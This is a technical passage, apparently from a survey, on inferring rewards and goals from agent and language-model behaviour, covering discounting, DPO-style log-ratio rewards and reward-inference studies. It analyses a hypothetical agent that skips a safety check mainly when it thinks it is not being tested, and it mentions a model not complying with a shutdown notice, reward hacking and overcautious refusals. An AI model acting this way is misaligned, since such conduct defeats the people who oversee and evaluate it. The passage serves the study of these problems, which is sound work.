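All three agents have the same reward and the same discounting. Suppose an observer sees the naive agent and assumes that it discounts exponentially and chooses optimally. The agent paid for a membership it never used, so the observer has to conclude that it enjoys buying memberships, or at least doesn't mind. The observer would also infer that the sophisticated agent dislikes exercise more than it does, because an exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.9 would value the full plan at 8.9 and go through with it.

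Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. An AI agent could discount non-exponentially without having anything like human impatience. For example, an agent might look a fixed number of steps ahead and ignore everything later. It may then abandon a plan when a new cost or reward comes within its horizon.

Knowing the correct form of discounting doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate define noisy versions of the three agents, which choose actions by the usual exponential rule. If every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, the behaviour of the naive and sophisticated agents determines the reward up to a modified kind of potential shaping, with one free number per state. We might want to predict what the agent would do if it discounted consistently, for example to help someone keep to a plan. But in nearly every such environment, the rewards that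 fit the observed behaviour give different predictions. Their theorem leaves open only the case where the consistent discount factor equals the agent's own discounting over the first step, which would be 0.5 for the gym agent.

### Beliefs mistaken for desires

An agent can also surprise us because it knows or believes something we haven't taken into account. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens. He probably doesn't, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they show their cards.

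Alice may have called because she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call because each is paired with a different belief about Bob's cards. We could learn more by watching her when she knows what Bob holds, but then we need to know what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the program Alice runs could show which reward she has, if we could read it and be sure that a variable named "probability of winning" actually represented that probability.

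The same confusion can arise if a language model behaves differently when it treats its situation as a test. Suppose an AI agent should run a safety check in every session but can skip it to save time. In 500 of 1,000 sessions, something in the transcript leads the agent to treat the session as a test. It skips the check in 5% of those sessions and 75% of the others.

An observer who doesn't record this difference sees the agent skip the check in 40% of sessions, which at temperature 1 implies a slight preference of 0.41 for running it. An observer who has only the sessions the agent treated as tests would infer a strong preference of 2.94 for running it. In the remaining sessions, the agent prefers skipping by 1.10. An observer who has several decisions from each session and fits two intentions with EM may well separate the two groups and label one "careful" and the other "careless".

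The two groups of sessions could reflect two different rewards. But a single reward also explains them if the agent gains 1.10 by skipping the check, expects to lose 4.04 when someone notices, and believes that someone will notice only in tests. A more innocent explanation fits equally well: the agent may want every check to happen, but believe that outside tests another program has usually run it already. EM can find the two groups, but it can't determine which explanation is true.

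Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and an observer can record these remarks. But a model may not mention everything that affects its choice. If our agent made such a remark in only 40% of the sessions it treated as tests, the other 300 would be mixed in with the sessions it did not treat as tests. The agent would skip the check in 49% of all sessions without a remark, compared with 75% of those it did not treat as tests. The observer would then underestimate how much the agent's behaviour depends on the test.

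As with the shutdown notice, a single reward defined on whole transcripts will automatically fit both rates of skipping, so the observer can't tell from the fit whether the model responded to a belief about tests. To find out, the observer has to decide which features of the text could signal a test and vary them while keeping the task the same.

### Agents without a stable goal

So far we have assumed that the agent has a reward, even when we couldn't identify it. But a trained system may have a goal that matches its training reward only in familiar situations, or it may have no consistent goal at all.

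Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The maze agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors is an example. Goal misgeneralisation differs from cases where the training reward was wrong from the start. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one such case, in which an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

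We can detect misgeneralisation from logs of new situations only if we assume something about the planner. When the maze agent walks past a blue door to a red ball, we could call it a competent seeker of red things or a confused seeker of doors. The first description is more natural because the agent walks directly to the ball, but this assumes that a confused agent would wander more. An agent that made a systematic mistake, such as taking every red object for a door, would walk just as directly.

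Before trying to infer which goal a system pursues, it would help to measure whether it pursues one at all. Fitting a reward is not enough, because every policy that gives each action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a stricter test, which is whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse rewards. An agent that always heads for one square passes easily, but explaining a device that picks its actions from a table of random numbers would usually require a different reward in nearly every state. Xu and Rivera tested the idea in small MDPs and explored how it might apply to language models.

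Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take a different approach and give the model a goal. They then measure how fully it uses its abilities to achieve it:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of abilities}-\text{random score}}.$$

In one task, the model has to choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower. It isn't told the blocks' heights, but it can measure them any number of times, with an error of about 10% each time. To find out what the model is capable of, the team first asks it only to estimate the height of a block, and records its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's average 17 cm and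 the model's average 16.5 cm, the model's goal-directedness is 0.75.

Dividing by ability means that a weak model doing its best can score 1 even if its towers are poor. Everitt and colleagues criticise earlier measures for equating goal-directedness with performance. Their own measure depends on the model trying hard when it only has to estimate heights. If it is just as careless when estimating, they will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

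They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on this task and three others. In the others, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, even when there were five blocks or fewer. The two best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored close enough to 1 that the team couldn't be certain they fell short of it. The models often failed by taking too few measurements. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat, and models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others.

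Much stronger models have appeared since, and the team couldn't systematically test the reasoning models of the time because they often made up the environment's replies. But the results show how a planner can vary with the task. Most of the models were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was all they had to do, and much worse when it was one step in a larger task. An observer who assumed the same planner throughout would infer that accuracy had a lower reward in the larger task, although the models were given a goal that depended on accuracy in both cases.

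## What do a language model's output probabilities reveal about a reward?

An observer of mice or storks has to estimate the policy from a limited number of recorded actions. An observer who runs a language model on their own computer can read the policy directly, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The remaining step is to infer the reward from the policy.

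We can treat the model as a policy in two ways. In the simpler one, the prompt $x$ is the state and the whole response $y$ is a single action that ends the episode. In the other, which Sun and van der Schaar use, each token is a separate action.

### One choice per response

Developers usually start reinforcement learning from a reference model that already writes well. They train it to earn a reward $R(x,y)$ but subtract a penalty for moving away from where it started. For each prompt, the objective is

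$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y|x)\,R(x,y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

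Solving this for $R$ and substituting it into the objective gives $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as shown in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this exponential form to control theory from 2005 to 2010 and adds that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

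If training reached the optimum, we can read the reward off the two models:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this equation to train models on human preferences without first fitting a separate reward model.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The first response's reward is then higher by $\beta\log(0.8/0.5)-\beta\log(0.2/0.5)=\beta\log4$, or about $1.39\beta$. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt.

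The probabilities therefore determine the differences in reward between responses to one prompt, in units of $\beta$. They don't determine $\beta$ itself. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that $\beta$, like a temperature, can be rescaled together with the reward. With a language model, though, the developers may have recorded the $\beta$ they used.

The probabilities also don't determine any term in the reward that depends only on the prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one question leaves them unchanged, because the model doesn't choose its questions. Rafailov and colleagues accept any of these equivalent rewards, since they only want the policy. But the probabilities can't show whether a model would rather write poems or fix code if it could pick its own tasks.

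### What training changed

Suppose the reference model already gave the two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model does the same. The inferred reward gap is zero, although the trained model still gives the first response four times as often as the second. The log-ratio measures only what training changed, so it omits any preference the reference model already had.

In the shutdown log, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices put not complying 2.6 temperatures above complying. If the reference model had split evenly, the log-ratio would attribute a gap of $2.6\beta$ to the training in between. If the reference model had also complied only 7% of the time, the gap would be zero, and the explanation would have to lie in earlier training. (For a group of responses, such as every way of not complying, the log-ratio gives a softened average of the group's rewards.)

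Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, infer a reward without a reference model. They treat a single model as soft-optimal and take the logarithm of its probabilities as the reward, up to a scale and a prompt-only term. This is equivalent to assuming a reference model that gives every response the same probability. In the second example, this method gives the first response an advantage of $1.39\beta$ instead of zero. Both calculations are consistent, because a model that maximises $R$ with a KL penalty is also soft-optimal for the combined reward $R+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The combined reward includes everything the reference model had learned, such as grammar and common phrases.

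The sampling method can also produce a spurious reward. Suppose the reference model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 2 to 4, so the answers appear 80% and 20% of the time. An observer who compared these frequencies with the original probabilities would infer a reward gap of $0.69\beta$, even without any training. Using the same sampling temperature for both models avoids this mistake. But training itself can sharpen a model in the same way, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows that adding the reference model's log-likelihood to the reward is equivalent to changing the reference model's temperature. An observer who sees only the two models' probabilities can't tell whether the reward includes this term or the temperature changed.

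### One choice per token

When each token is a separate action, future rewards usually count in full ($\gamma=1$). Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of token $t$, $r_t$ for its reward, and $V_t$ for $V(s_t)$, the value of the text before it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that at the optimum

$$\beta\,\ell_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t,$$

so each token's log-ratio is its reward after potential shaping, with the value function as the potential. Summed along a response, the values cancel except for the one at the prompt, and the total is the response's reward minus $V_0$.

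Suppose a response has two tokens, first A or B and then C or D, and the reference model chooses each with probability 0.5. Only the response AC earns a reward, which is 1.61 and comes with the last token. With $\beta=1$, the optimal model chooses A 75% of the time. After A, it chooses C 83% of the time, and after B, it still chooses C 50% of the time.

| Response | Reward | Log-ratio, first token | Log-ratio, second token | Sum |
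|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1.61 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| AD | 0 | 0.41 | −1.10 | −0.69 |
| BC | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| BD | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

Every sum is 0.69 below the true reward, so the differences between whole responses are correct. But the log-ratios of individual tokens don't show where the reward was given. A has a positive log-ratio although it received no reward, because it makes the rewarded ending possible. The log-ratios would be the same if the developers had given part of the reward for A, with suitable adjustments elsewhere. Per-token scores can still help locate the words that make a response good or bad.

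Reading rewards from the model's raw scores is no better. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and turns the logits into probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues treat the logits as long-run values, so a token's reward is its logit minus the soft value of the next state. Adding 10 to every logit at one point in the text leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises every inferred reward at that point by 10 and lowers the inferred reward of the preceding token by 10. Ordinary training on text depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favour one set of logits over another that gives the same probabilities.

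*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the values no longer cancel along an agent's trajectory when a tool or user may reply unpredictably. Suppose an agent can only run a search, which succeeds half the time. Success earns 10 and failure earns 0. The trained and reference models behave identically, so every log-ratio is zero whether a run earned 10 or 0. The log-ratios still measure an action's advantage, which is how good it is compared with the alternatives in the same state. Comparing the log-ratios of whole runs from the same prompt works for plain text, but for an agent it leaves out the part of the reward that comes from luck.

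### Supervised fine-tuning as IRL

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to make a set of example responses more probable, and no reward appears anywhere. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that this is nonetheless equivalent to a form of IRL. They start from IQ-Learn, a method from 2021 that searches for long-run values instead of rewards. With deterministic transitions, no discounting, a temperature of 1 and no extra penalty on the reward, its objective is

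$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big],$$

where the averages are over the example responses. Because $\log\pi(a_t|s_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$, we can replace each $Q(s_t,a_t)$ with $\log\pi(a_t|s_t)+V(s_t)$. The values then cancel, and what remains is $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big]$, which is exactly what supervised fine-tuning maximises.

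The proof works because the reward can be any function of the text and the next token. As with the M-step that could skip planning, such a reward contains no information beyond the policy. Rafailov and colleagues observed in 2024 that any language model, even one with random weights, is soft-optimal for some reward. Li, Xu and colleagues prove a similar equivalence that also covers pre-training, and they state that even full knowledge of the expert's policy isn't enough to approximate the true reward. Their guarantee covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

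Li, Vu and colleagues also present a theorem that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. But the theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, such as the sum of its squares, whereas the equivalence holds only without one. The proof also assumes that the best-fitting policy matches the examples exactly. The penalty's slope is then zero, so the "true" reward in the theorem is the one with the smallest penalty. For the sum of squares, that reward is zero everywhere, whatever the examples were.

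Taking a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities as the reward also has the practical drawback of penalising length, because log-probabilities are never positive and each extra token lowers the total. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 scores −10.5, while a one-token refusal with probability 0.01 scores −4.6. Li, Vu and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probabilities of a reference model, a copy saved halfway through the same fine-tuning run. They tried copies from other points in the run, and the halfway copy gave the best results when they trained the model further on the inferred reward. This is a sensible way to choose a training signal, but the inferred reward describes only what the second half of fine-tuning rewarded.

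### A missing or mistaken reference model

If an observer uses a stand-in for the true reference model, the inferred reward is wrong by

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{stand-in}}(y|x)},$$

apart from a prompt-only term. In the first example, the true reference model split evenly and training raised the first response to 0.8. Suppose the observer has only an earlier model that gave it 0.9. The inferred gap is then $-0.81\beta$, so the observer concludes that training penalised the response it in fact rewarded.

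This situation is common, because most developers don't release intermediate versions of their models. Oh and colleagues measured its effect in a case where they knew the true reference model. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and used the log-ratios to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. They picked a successful attempt every time with the true reference model, but beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points with the base model from before instruction training. Averaging the weights of the base and final models gave a reference that recovered about 60% of the difference. In a second game, where moves go wrong a fifth of the time, all three references helped about equally and fell well short of the best possible choice. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the game's randomness.

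### Training that stopped early or ran in stages

The formula also assumes that training reached its optimum. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is barely falsifiable for public models, because outsiders seldom know the full training set-up.

Stopping training early can leave the order of the inferred rewards unchanged. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers training in rounds, where each round uses the latest model as its reference. If every round reaches its own optimum, the model after $t$ rounds satisfies $\pi_t\propto\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{t\eta R}$, where $\eta$ is $1/\beta$ for a single round. Stopping after 10 rounds instead of 20 therefore halves every inferred reward gap but keeps the order. Because the exponent grows with $t$, the published $\beta$ of a single round gives the wrong scale for the whole run.

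Ordinary training takes small gradient steps instead, and these can make the log-ratios rank responses differently from their rewards. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, raises a response's logit in proportion to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and starting probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the best response rises to 22% and the second-best to 46%. The second-best has the larger log-ratio, so an observer would rank it first. A KL penalty would not change this step, because the step starts at the reference model, where the penalty's gradient is zero.

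Huang and colleagues prove that the effect can be extreme. In a case they construct, the starting model gives an optimal response at least a sixth of the time. Training drives that probability close to zero before it recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. This happens even with exact gradients, with or without a KL penalty to the starting model. An observer who examined the model at the low point would infer that the reward heavily penalised the best response.

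Many algorithms have no explicit KL penalty and instead clip each update so that no probability changes much at once. The formula need not hold for these algorithms. Oh and colleagues argue that it does, because clipping keeps the KL divergence small, but clipping normally compares the model with the version that produced the latest batch of responses, so the model can move far from the original over many updates. Even a model that stays close to the original need not have changed its probabilities in proportion to $e^{R/\beta}$.

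When training has several stages, the log-ratio to the base model adds them together. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives this for stages that each take the previous model as their reference:

$$\pi_N(y|x)\propto\pi_0(y|x)\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{t=1}^N R_t(x,y)\Big).$$

If the first stage rewarded admitting uncertainty and the second penalised it equally, the final model would admit uncertainty as often as the base model, and the observer would infer that neither stage had any effect. An observer who also had the model from between the stages could recover both rewards separately.

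A single reinforcement-learning run may contain several such stages. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reset the reference model partway through training when results suddenly worsened or the KL divergence jumped. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that repeated resets have the same optimum as keeping the first reference and lowering $\beta$ to match, provided every round converges. Resetting still gave better models in its experiments, which suggests that at least one of the two procedures did not reach the shared optimum.

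### Hidden personas

The 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues points out that language models learn from text by people with a wide variety of goals, priorities and skills. A model may therefore contain several personas, each with a consistent way of responding. A persona could play the part of an intention, and so could an unstated guess about what the task is. If $\rho_k(x)$ is the probability that prompt $x$ brings out persona $k$, then

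$$\pi(y|x)=\sum_k\rho_k(x)\,\pi_k(y|x),\qquad\pi_k(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R_k(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_k(x)}.$$

The E-step would compute each persona's responsibility for each sampled response, and the M-step would refit the rewards $R_k$ and the shares. Unlike in simple comparisons, $Z_k(x)$ does not cancel, because it varies between personas. The observer would have to estimate it, for instance by averaging $e^{R_k/\beta}$ over samples from the reference model.

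As with goals that switch, the rewards must be simple. Otherwise a single reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, reproduces the mixture exactly, and EM has no basis for separating it into several rewards.

Drawing many samples from one prompt doesn't by itself reveal personas either, because each sample may come from a different one. If the observer records one yes-or-no choice per response, a thousand responses are like a thousand agents seen once each, and they show only the average. To tell personas apart, the observer needs several choices from each response, and these must vary together across responses. As with two types of agent, three choices per response are enough to separate two personas if the choices are independent given the persona.

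That independence is doubtful in text, because the model conditions each choice on the earlier ones. Suppose two equally common personas make a cautious choice with probability 0.9 and 0.1. A model with no personas that repeats its previous choice 82% of the time produces the same frequencies for the first two choices. The cola study had the same problem of telling habit from taste, but here the observer can intervene by writing the start of a response, with a bold choice followed by a cautious one, and reading off the probability that the next choice is cautious. It is 50% under the two personas, because the two choices support each persona equally, and 82% under the habit.

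The reference model may contain the same personas, so it needs the same examination. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models outputs as a mixture of an old mode and a new one and derives the reward that would change only their shares. Suppose training raises the second persona's share from 10% to 50% and leaves both personas' behaviour unchanged. Responses that only the second persona gives then have a log-ratio of $\log5=1.61$, and those that only the first gives have $\log(5/9)=-0.59$. An observer could describe this as one reward, worth $2.2\beta$, for sounding like the second persona, or as two personas with unchanged goals, one of which now appears more often. The two descriptions agree on the probability of every response.

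## How well have inferred rewards explained real language models?

The log-ratio gives every response a reward but doesn't show what the reward is for. Several research groups have therefore inferred rewards from language models in forms that are easier to inspect or reuse. To test their methods, most of them train a model on a known reward, infer a reward from how its outputs changed, and compare the two.

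### Telling a trained model from an untrained one

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to continue prompts without toxic language. The training reward was the score of a toxicity classifier. For each prompt, they collected one continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model, $y^+$, and one from the model before this training, $y^-$. They then fitted a reward under which $y^+$ tends to score higher:

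$$P(y^+\text{ preferred to }y^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(y^+)-\phi(y^-))}}.$$

Here $\phi(y)$ is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, $\theta$ holds one weight for each number, and $\alpha$ is a fixed inverse temperature. Only $\theta$ changes during the fit.

This is the exponential rule for noisy comparisons, but nobody compared the texts. The "preferred" text is the one the trained model wrote, so the fit learns to tell the two models apart. This is a reasonable way to estimate a reward, as the last section's first example illustrates. The reference model gave two responses probabilities of 0.5 each, and the trained model gave them 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose we see one of each response and know that each model wrote one. The probability that the trained model wrote the first is proportional to $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, and the probability that it wrote the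 second is proportional to $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. The odds that it wrote the first are therefore 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39, the same reward gap (in units of $\beta$) that the log-ratio gave.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea with five candidates per prompt, one from the trained model and four from the untrained one. A separate network with 98 million parameters is trained to pick out the trained model's response, and its score serves as the reward. The paper proves that this determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, if the trained model follows the usual formula. Both methods need only samples, so an observer could use them on a model whose probabilities are hidden. But even with unlimited data, they can't reveal more about the reward than the log-ratio does.

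Beigi and colleagues tested their method on Llama-2-7B, using five published reward models as the true rewards. In the text, they report a rank correlation of at least 0.89 between inferred and true rewards in every case, but their table shows correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, with only one of the five reaching 0.89. The inferred and true rewards gave the higher score to the same response in 84 to 88% of pairs. These are still good results, particularly since the training was not guaranteed to reach its optimum.

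The reward that Bou and colleagues fitted picked out the trained model's continuation 75% of the time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. The trained model and the model it is compared with often write similar things, which limits how high these figures can be. In the two-response example, even the true reward would pick correctly only 65% of the time, because half the pairs would contain the same response twice. When used to score single texts for toxicity, the inferred reward ranked a toxic text below a non-toxic one 83% of the time for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. When Bou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reward for helpfulness, the corresponding figure was 70% for both models.

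### When the data already contain the answer

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to reconstruct the training goal of two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters), which they too had trained to avoid toxic language. They fitted a linear reward by a maximum-margin method, looking for weights that make the preferred texts outscore the others by a set amount.

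The weak point is how the team chose the preferred texts. In a small demonstration, they took only the non-toxic outputs of the trained model and only the toxic outputs of the untrained one. In the main experiment, they used 1,500 sentences from a dataset labelled for toxicity. The toxic half represented the model's outputs before training, and the non-toxic half its outputs after. The team describes these as perfect demonstrations, but real outputs don't come sorted by toxicity. If the team had sorted the texts by length instead, the same method would have found a reward for length.

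The paper reports that the inferred rewards classified 84% and 89% of sentences correctly, but the error analysis in its appendix gives lower figures. On a test set that was half toxic, the smaller model's reward recognised 99% of the non-toxic sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones, for an overall accuracy of 75%. The larger model's reward classified 85% of the sentences correctly.

The appendix also shows that the reward inferred for the larger model agreed with the true training reward on only 72% of the test sentences. We calculate from the published figures that the training reward misclassified about 17% of the sentences. The inferred reward classified nearly nine in ten of those correctly. That would be useful in a toxicity filter, but a faithful reconstruction of the training reward should reproduce its mistakes. The inferred reward probably learned to recognise toxicity from the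 sorted sentences rather than from the model's behaviour.

Joselowitz and colleagues also fitted rewards to data from a training run that had barely changed the models' toxicity. The reward inferred from the smaller model classified every sentence as non-toxic, as we should expect when training changes so little. They suggest using such failures to detect training that didn't work.

The researchers saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting, and they discuss non-identifiability because eight of these rewards classified well but gave quite different scores. Some seemed to penalise toxicity and others to reward its absence. The researchers see this as a strength, because the rewards might reflect the variety of human preferences. However, scores of 5 for a polite answer and 0 for a toxic one differ from scores of 0 and −5 only by a constant, so "rewards politeness" and "penalises toxicity"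 describe the same preference.

### What a narrowing posterior measures

Bou and colleagues estimate a posterior, a probability distribution over rewards given the data, instead of a single reward. A wide posterior means that many different weights fit the data. This is an improvement on reporting one answer with no indication of its uncertainty. But they also claim that the posterior narrows because their procedure removes non-identifiability.

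Their procedure splits the data into five equal parts and updates the posterior on each part in turn. They measure the posterior's width by its log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the log-determinant was −196 after one round of fitting and −897 after five, although both fits were about equally accurate.

The paper doesn't state how much data the single round used. If it used one part, the five-round fit had five times as much data, and more data narrows any posterior. If it used all the data, exact calculations would have given the same posterior both times, because Bayes' rule doesn't depend on whether data arrive in one batch or five. The difference would then come from the approximation, which ran for 3,000 optimisation steps in the single round and 15,000 across the five. Either way, the comparison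 provides no evidence that the procedure has excluded a rival reward that produces the same behaviour.

The change is also smaller than it looks, because the log-determinant adds up over all the weights. This model's internal representations have 2,048 numbers. If each has one weight, the typical standard deviation of a weight fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The same arithmetic reverses the team's conclusion that larger models have more identifiable rewards, which they drew from the 8-billion-parameter model's log-determinant of −1,285. That model has 4,096 weights, so their typical standard deviation was 0.85, slightly above the smaller model's 0.80.

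A more serious problem is that the approximation treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. Each weight has a standard deviation of 1 before seeing the data, and the data fix the sum to within 0.1. Each weight is still uncertain by about 0.71, because one can go up while the other goes down, but the independent approximation gives an uncertainty of 0.10 for each. It therefore understates the uncertainty most when different rewards fit equally well, which is the situation it is supposed to detect.

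The posterior also can't represent uncertainty about anything the team fixed in advance. Fixing $\alpha$ sets the reward's scale by convention. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, the posterior will still narrow as data accumulate, but around the best-fitting weighted sum rather than the true reward. Bou and colleagues list the linear form and the frozen features among their limitations.

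The posterior is more convincing as a warning about unfamiliar text. The team inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether the reward's uncertainty could identify the affected outputs. It ranked an affected output above a clean one 86 to 88% of the time. The toxicity classifier did so 55 to 58% of the time, though harmless keywords need not change a toxicity score. The team also reports a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's variance and the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the formulas, since the variance of a linear reward is a weighted sum of squared features.

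### Retraining as a test

A correlation compares two rewards on texts already collected. A stricter test is to retrain the model from its original starting point, using the inferred reward, and check whether it ends up behaving like the original trained model. This is stricter because the training will push the model towards texts that the inferred reward scores too highly, including texts that neither the starting model nor the original trained model would have written.

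When Bou and colleagues retrained a model on the reward from the first of their five rounds, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. If the first round was the single-round fit in their earlier comparison, accuracy on pairs would not have revealed the problem, since that fit picked the trained model's text 76% of the time, against 75% after five rounds. Bou and colleagues attribute the problem to the wide posterior. But the retraining used only the posterior's average, so a better estimate of that average, from more data or more optimisation, is enough to explain the improvement.

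The other two studies allow a comparison with the untrained model:

| Model and measure | Before training | Trained on true reward | Trained on inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, probability of toxic text | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia 410M, probability of toxic text | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, average true reward | 2.15 | 4.55 | 4.41 |
| Llama-2-7B, KL divergence from the model trained on the true reward | 0.046 | 0 | 0.024 |

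The second row is weak evidence because the true reward reduced toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points. Almost any reward that did little harm would have come close to that result.

In Beigi and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7B, the inferred reward recovered 94% of the gain in true reward. GPT-4 judged the retrained model's answers better than the original's 48% of the time, which is close to a tie. But the KL divergence fell by only about half, so two models can earn nearly the same reward and seem equally good to a judge while differing in what they write.

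Beigi and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, a method from Rafailov and colleagues, using the trained model's outputs as the preferred ones. This produced a closer copy, with a KL divergence of 0.018 and an average reward of 4.52, without fitting a separate reward. A model's behaviour can therefore be reproduced without an explicit account of its reward, so a successful copy isn't strong evidence that such an account is correct.

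Retraining can't separate rewards that lead to the same policy, because they all pass the test. The test also covers only the prompts used in it. Suppose the true reward penalises insults in English but slightly favours them in German. If all the prompts and outputs are in English, a reward that penalises insults in every language will pass, but its predictions will be wrong for German prompts.

Some uses only require a good copy of the expert model's behaviour. *rePIRL* (2026) infers a reward for each token from an expert model's reasoning, in order to train other models. It favours an explicit reward partly because developers can combine it with another, such as a penalty for long-winded reasoning. Potential shaping does no harm here, since it leaves the best policy unchanged even with the penalty added. The inferred reward's unknown scale does matter, because it determines how heavily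 the penalty counts.

### Putting a reward into words

A network that scores responses is not much easier to understand than the model it describes, so Beigi and colleagues break down their inferred reward with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature raises or lowers the score by a definite amount. The team wanted to find the features behind reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in ways its developers didn't intend.

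They flagged features that contributed an unusually large amount to the score on examples of known hacking. These included restating points and adding needless caveats for a model that had learned to write overlong answers, and stock refusals for an overcautious model. Penalising the flagged features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because changing the reward changed the behaviour in the predicted direction. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, so it can explain only problems that someone has already noticed.

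Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present Obj-Disco, a method that doesn't need such examples. It describes a reward as a weighted sum of objectives in plain English. One language model reads responses from successive checkpoints (copies of the trained model saved during training) and proposes objectives that might explain how the responses changed. A second model scores responses on each objective. The program keeps the objective that best predicts the part of the reward still unexplained, then repeats the process on the responses that the objectives kept so far explain worst.

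Obj-Disco therefore has access to the reward's scores and summarises that reward, whereas IRL infers a hidden reward from behaviour. Obj-Disco is useful to developers, who often train on reward models they don't understand, but an outsider with only the finished model couldn't use it.

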